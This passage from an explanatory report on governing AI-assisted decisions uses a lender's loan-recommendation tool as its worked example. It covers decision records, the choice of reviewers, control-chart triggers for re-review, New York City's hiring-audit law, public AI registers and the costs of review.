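- Extra right decisions: 21 per 1,000 files, or 420 a year.

The control score rises to 3, but the tool still fails on contestability. If the lender also writes clearer refusal letters, and 800 traders appeal and 320 win, it corrects about 30% of wrong refusals. That raises the contestability score to 3 as well, and the lender could then approve the tool with conditions.

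The new audit would be good evidence that officers stick to their own judgement more often, since a rise from 15 to 36 out of 60 is far larger than chance would produce. It would be weak evidence that they now outperform the AI, because they would make 36 correct overrides and 30 wrong ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Confirming a lead of 0.6 percentage points would take about 14,300 files, which is more than eight months of applications.

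The condition should therefore set targets for how often officers keep a right answer and how often they accept good advice, both of which the lender can measure. It needs both because officers who became stubborn could reject enough good advice to cancel the gain from keeping right answers.

### The decision record

The decision record has to let someone who took no part in the decision work out what the lender knew, what it decided and what it promised to do. Kim and colleagues' report template covers part of this, with spaces for the date, the people interviewed, the documents reviewed, the ratings and the steps that would raise each low grade. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI policy in US states, suggests four questions for testing any rule or policy on AI: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority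 to correct it. The decision record should include answers to these questions too.

The lender's record after its first evaluation, before it has made any changes, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse loans to sole traders, 20,000 applications a year |
| The AI's part | The supplier's tool summarises the accounts and recommends an outcome, and a loan officer decides |
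| What the lender evaluated | The tool and model version in use on the audit dates, with 10 officers and 48 minutes a file |
| People affected | Applicants and their employees |
| Harm tracked | Wrong refusals, estimated from a yearly sample, and unpaid loans |
| Evidence | An audit of 1,000 files, 200 refusals without an appeal, 240 appeals and the fallback test |
| Scores | Dependence 3, control 2, contestability 2, advantage 4, responsibility 4 |
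| Not known | Whether officers catch as many errors in ordinary work as in the audit |
| Verdict | Redesign |
| Limits for now | Officers decide files with irregular accounts without seeing a recommendation |
| Conditions for approval | Officers keep at least 60% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and accept at least 80% of its right answers when they are wrong; new refusal letters within 30 days |
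| Objections | The head of lending asked for 14 officers and the chief executive refused |
| Owner | The head of lending, who can suspend the tool, refuse a new version, relax targets and pay for overtime |
| How a trader complains | By replying to the refusal letter; an officer new to the file decides within five working days |
| Next review | In six months, or earlier if a trigger occurs |
| If a condition fails | The limits stay in place, and the chief executive decides within 30 days whether to stop using the tool |

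The limit on irregular files comes from the first audit, where dividing the files this way would have given 92% accuracy, better than the redesigned process is likely to achieve. However, the lender got both the idea and the figure from the same files, so it should test the split on new ones. If the split still does better, the lender should keep it permanently.

"Improve officer training" would be a poor condition, because nobody could tell when the lender had met it. Each condition needs a number or a finished task, a date, a person responsible and a consequence if it isn't met. The lender should also publish a short version of the record so that traders know how to complain.

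### Who carries out the review

Many companies manage risk through *three lines of defence*. The business function manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk and compliance function advises and checks it, and internal audit reports independently to the board. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), guidance from Australia's Gradient Institute, argues that AI can weaken all three. Managers may not be used to stating an objective as precisely as a model requires. The people checking the rules a model learns may be unable to read them. Auditors are used to asking staff why they made a decision, but an automated system may have kept no record of its reasons.

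| Reviewer | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Knows how the decision works every day | Marks her own work and benefits from the saving |
| Independent risk staff | Can choose the test files and run the audit | Depend on what the business tells them |
| Committee | Hears from several departments | Each member may assume that another has read the evidence |
| Internal audit | Reports to the board | Usually arrives after the decision, and may lack technical skill |
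| Outside auditor | Has no stake in the original choice | The client often pays, sets the scope and controls access |

Caetano and colleagues also conclude, partly from talking to risk and compliance staff, that organisations have incentives to underestimate a risk when the assessment leaves room for discretion. At the lender, nobody whose bonus depends on the $464,000 saving should assign the scores.

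The head of lending can collect the evidence, but risk staff should select the files and calculate the results. A committee can hear objections, but one executive should then make the decision and sign it. That would normally be the chief executive, who also set the team at 10 officers and may not want to hear that it is too small, so risk staff should be able to take a disagreement to the board. The committee should keep minutes it would be willing to show a judge, since a US court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict.

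An outside auditor helps only if the lender asks them to examine the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its rules do not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). At the lender, an audit of the tool alone would report 90% accuracy but would not show that the officers' review lowers it to 88.5%.

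The choice of measure can also hide bias. When a tool gives candidates a score, the New York rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144*, by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), shows that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, it looks balanced on this measure. But if men hold 18 of the top 20 scores, an employer that interviews the top 20 will meet 18 men and two women. Filippi and colleagues had a commercial interest in better audits because they worked for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing services, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

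Auditors can go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audit criteria for the New York law that add governance and risk assessment to the required comparison of groups, on the grounds that mathematical measures of bias are insufficient on their own. The client has to agree to pay for the extra work.

Outside auditors are also limited by the access they get. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, say that an independent evaluator needs freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat the tests, and enough continuity to keep assessing the system over time. They examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI and found that teams which designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind it were at most partially independent. The paper is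 about testing AI models, but a company's auditor can be in the same position. If the supplier runs the lender's test files and sends back a spreadsheet, the auditor cannot check whether the supplier used the version that officers see. The contract should let the auditor run the files directly.

### When to review again

A fixed review date is necessary because some problems set off no alarm. Between reviews, the lender can use these triggers:

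| Trigger | Threshold at the lender | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | Notice from the supplier, or changed answers on the 200 test files | Compare the old and new versions file by file |
| Incident | One fault that could affect several traders | The head of lending decides within two days whether to order a partial stop |
| Overrides | A monthly rate below 3.0% or above 6.0% | Read a sample of that month's overrides |
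| Appeals | Fewer than 7 or more than 33 in a month | Check the letters and the reasons for refusal |
| Working conditions | A cut in officers, a new speed target or a new rule on overrides | Plant extra errors for the next month |

The thresholds for overrides come from a *control chart*, which plots a figure month by month and marks the range in which it would normally vary by chance. The lender makes about 1,667 decisions a month and has an override rate of 4.5%. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side:

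- Standard error: √(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 1,667) = about 0.51 percentage points.
- Lower limit: 4.5 − (3 × 0.51) = about 3.0%, or 50 overrides.
- Upper limit: 4.5 + (3 × 0.51) = about 6.0%, or 100 overrides.

If nothing changed, chance would push the rate outside these limits about once in 30 years, so a month outside them deserves an explanation. The limits for appeals use the same method. With an average of 20 appeals a month, the standard error is about √20, or 4.5, so the range is 7 to 33.

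The 4.5% rate comes from an audit of only 1,000 files, so the true rate could easily be 3.3% or 5.7%. Officers in the audit also recorded their own answer first, which they don't do for most files. The lender should recalculate the centre of the chart from a year of ordinary decisions, which its software has already logged.

It should also reset the chart after any planned change. If the redesign works, officers will make 36 correct overrides and 30 wrong ones per 1,000 files, an override rate of 6.6%. That is above the upper limit, so without a reset the chart would signal a problem even though the officers had improved.

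Monthly limits are slow to reveal a small change. If the rate fell from 4.5% to 3.5%, the chart would have a 12% chance of signalling it in any one month, so the lender would wait about eight months on average. A common extra rule is to investigate after eight consecutive months on the same side of the usual rate. Checking weekly does not help much, because with 385 decisions a week the limits widen to 1.3% and 7.7%. For a single officer with 167 files a month, the lower limit is zero, so the limits could never reveal that she had stopped overriding the tool.

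The override rate can also stay steady while decisions get worse. Suppose the tool's accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, and officers keep accepting its advice as readily as before. The override rate would rise only from 4.5% to about 4.9%, well inside the limits, but final accuracy would drop from 88.5% to about 84.7%, or around 770 more wrong decisions a year. The lender would be more likely to notice by rerunning the 200 test files every month, because the tool would get about 10 more of them wrong. Rerunning the same files would not catch a change in the traders, such as a new type of business that the files don't include, so the lender should replace some of them each year.

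### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest public record of compulsory reviews of this kind. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people there have had to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law, using no such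 tool, or claiming that its recruiters give the score less weight.

The city's reviews of the published audits were weak as well. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

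The difference between one problem and 17 is a rare direct measurement of how much a second reviewer can add. The lender could measure this too by having internal audit rescore a few of the risk staff's files without seeing the original marks. However, the 17 were only potential problems, and DLA Piper has a commercial reason to emphasise the risk of penalties because it advises employers on the law.

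The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The Comptroller's audit therefore led to promises about enforcement, but it did not measure whether the law made hiring fairer. A study by Groves and colleagues, which Gaikwad and colleagues cite, found that the law had established a procedure for compliance and left remedies to other mechanisms. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which suggests that the published audits had not answered that question.

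The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar problem. City & State (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to declare which tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A record number could mean more complete reporting, more tools, or both.

### Registers in Canada and the United States

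A *register* is a public list of the AI systems an organisation uses. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so the register probably leaves out some systems, though many small agencies may have no AI systems to list.

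Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and expected results. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, recognise its failures or combine its output with their own judgement. Many describe a system that classifies or summarises documents but do not mention that it could make mistakes. About a quarter do not state what data the system uses. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". One system highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. An evaluator would need to know how often officers look beyond those details, but the register has no field for this.

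The study looked at how departments describe their systems, so it can't show whether decisions are good or bad. A department may train its staff well and not mention it. The researchers also interpreted the entries through a theory that emphasises human discretion, and did not calculate how often different coders agreed. Still, an organisation that copied the register's fields for its own decisions would record almost nothing about control or appeals.

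The US federal government has required agencies to list their AI uses since December 2020. It added rules on notice, opting out, human review and appeal in 2024, then dropped the notice and opt-out rules in April 2025. Gaikwad and colleagues, who trace these changes, also cite a review of public records that could verify agencies' compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without leaving public evidence, but people affected by their decisions could not have known that.

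Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and compared 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who receives no notice has no claim under it. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that lists and published plans may win public trust before anyone can challenge a decision. They have no data on trust and present this as a risk for others to test.

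### Outside and internal reviews

Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems. A large private company had built a tool for tagging business documents, and a public agency was testing one to help allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the company's tool and seven about the agency's. They found that the company's managers had pushed for an AI project with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use.

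The findings show that an outsider with good questions can identify what went wrong, but not that the review would have changed anything, because the company had already abandoned the tool. The researchers did not collect data on how well the system performed in either case. The six experts judged the method after a short presentation, without applying it themselves. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped to fund the work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would randomly assign organisations to use the method and follow them over several years.

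There is less evidence on internal reviews. Caetano and colleagues offer practical guidance based on past failures but do not measure whether companies that follow it make better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of tools for responsible AI, about two-thirds of which came with no evidence, even suggestive, that they were usable or effective. They also cite a study by Birhane and colleagues, which found that audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors focus on the model's output and overlook the organisation around it.

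None of this research compares the number of wrong decisions before and after a review, or between organisations with and without one. The lender could produce such evidence itself by training five of its officers six months before the other five and comparing the two groups' results during those months. With about 30 relevant cases in each group, it could detect a rise from 25% to 60% in the share of cases where officers held firm, but would probably miss a rise to 40%.

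### What review costs

Kim and colleagues report that people they interviewed saw money and time as obstacles to outside review, but they give no figures. One corporate lawyer could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The lender can at least estimate the cost of its internal work, assuming that three senior officers sit on the panel:

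| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Officers' first judgements on 1,000 audit files | 1,500 |
| Panel grades the 210 disputed files | 945 |
| Panel decides 200 refusals again | 900 |
| Officers decide 200 files with planted errors | 160 |
| Total | 3,505 |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $210,000, a little over half of the $400,000 the lender spends on the licence, audits, appeals and other review. The work also takes more than two officers' working years. The 10 officers have no spare hours, so the lender must hire people for this work or spend less time on each file.

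Running the 1,000-file audit every two years would save an average of about $73,000 a year. The planted errors would continue between audits, but 200 results a year would reveal only a large change in how many errors officers catch. A new lender, or one that has just replaced its model, should not use the two-year schedule. Kim and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can afford only one outside review should hold it before anyone builds the system. The lender's equivalent is to test the tool on past files before signing the contract, when walking away costs almost nothing.

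The lender gets back only part of what it spends on review. If all 420 extra right decisions a year were approvals of sound traders it would otherwise have refused, it would earn about $84,000 more (420 × $200). Most of the benefit would go to the traders, and a finance director who looked only at the lender's accounts would have good reason to cut the audit. The decision record should therefore list the review's cost next to the number of wrong decisions the lender expects it to prevent.
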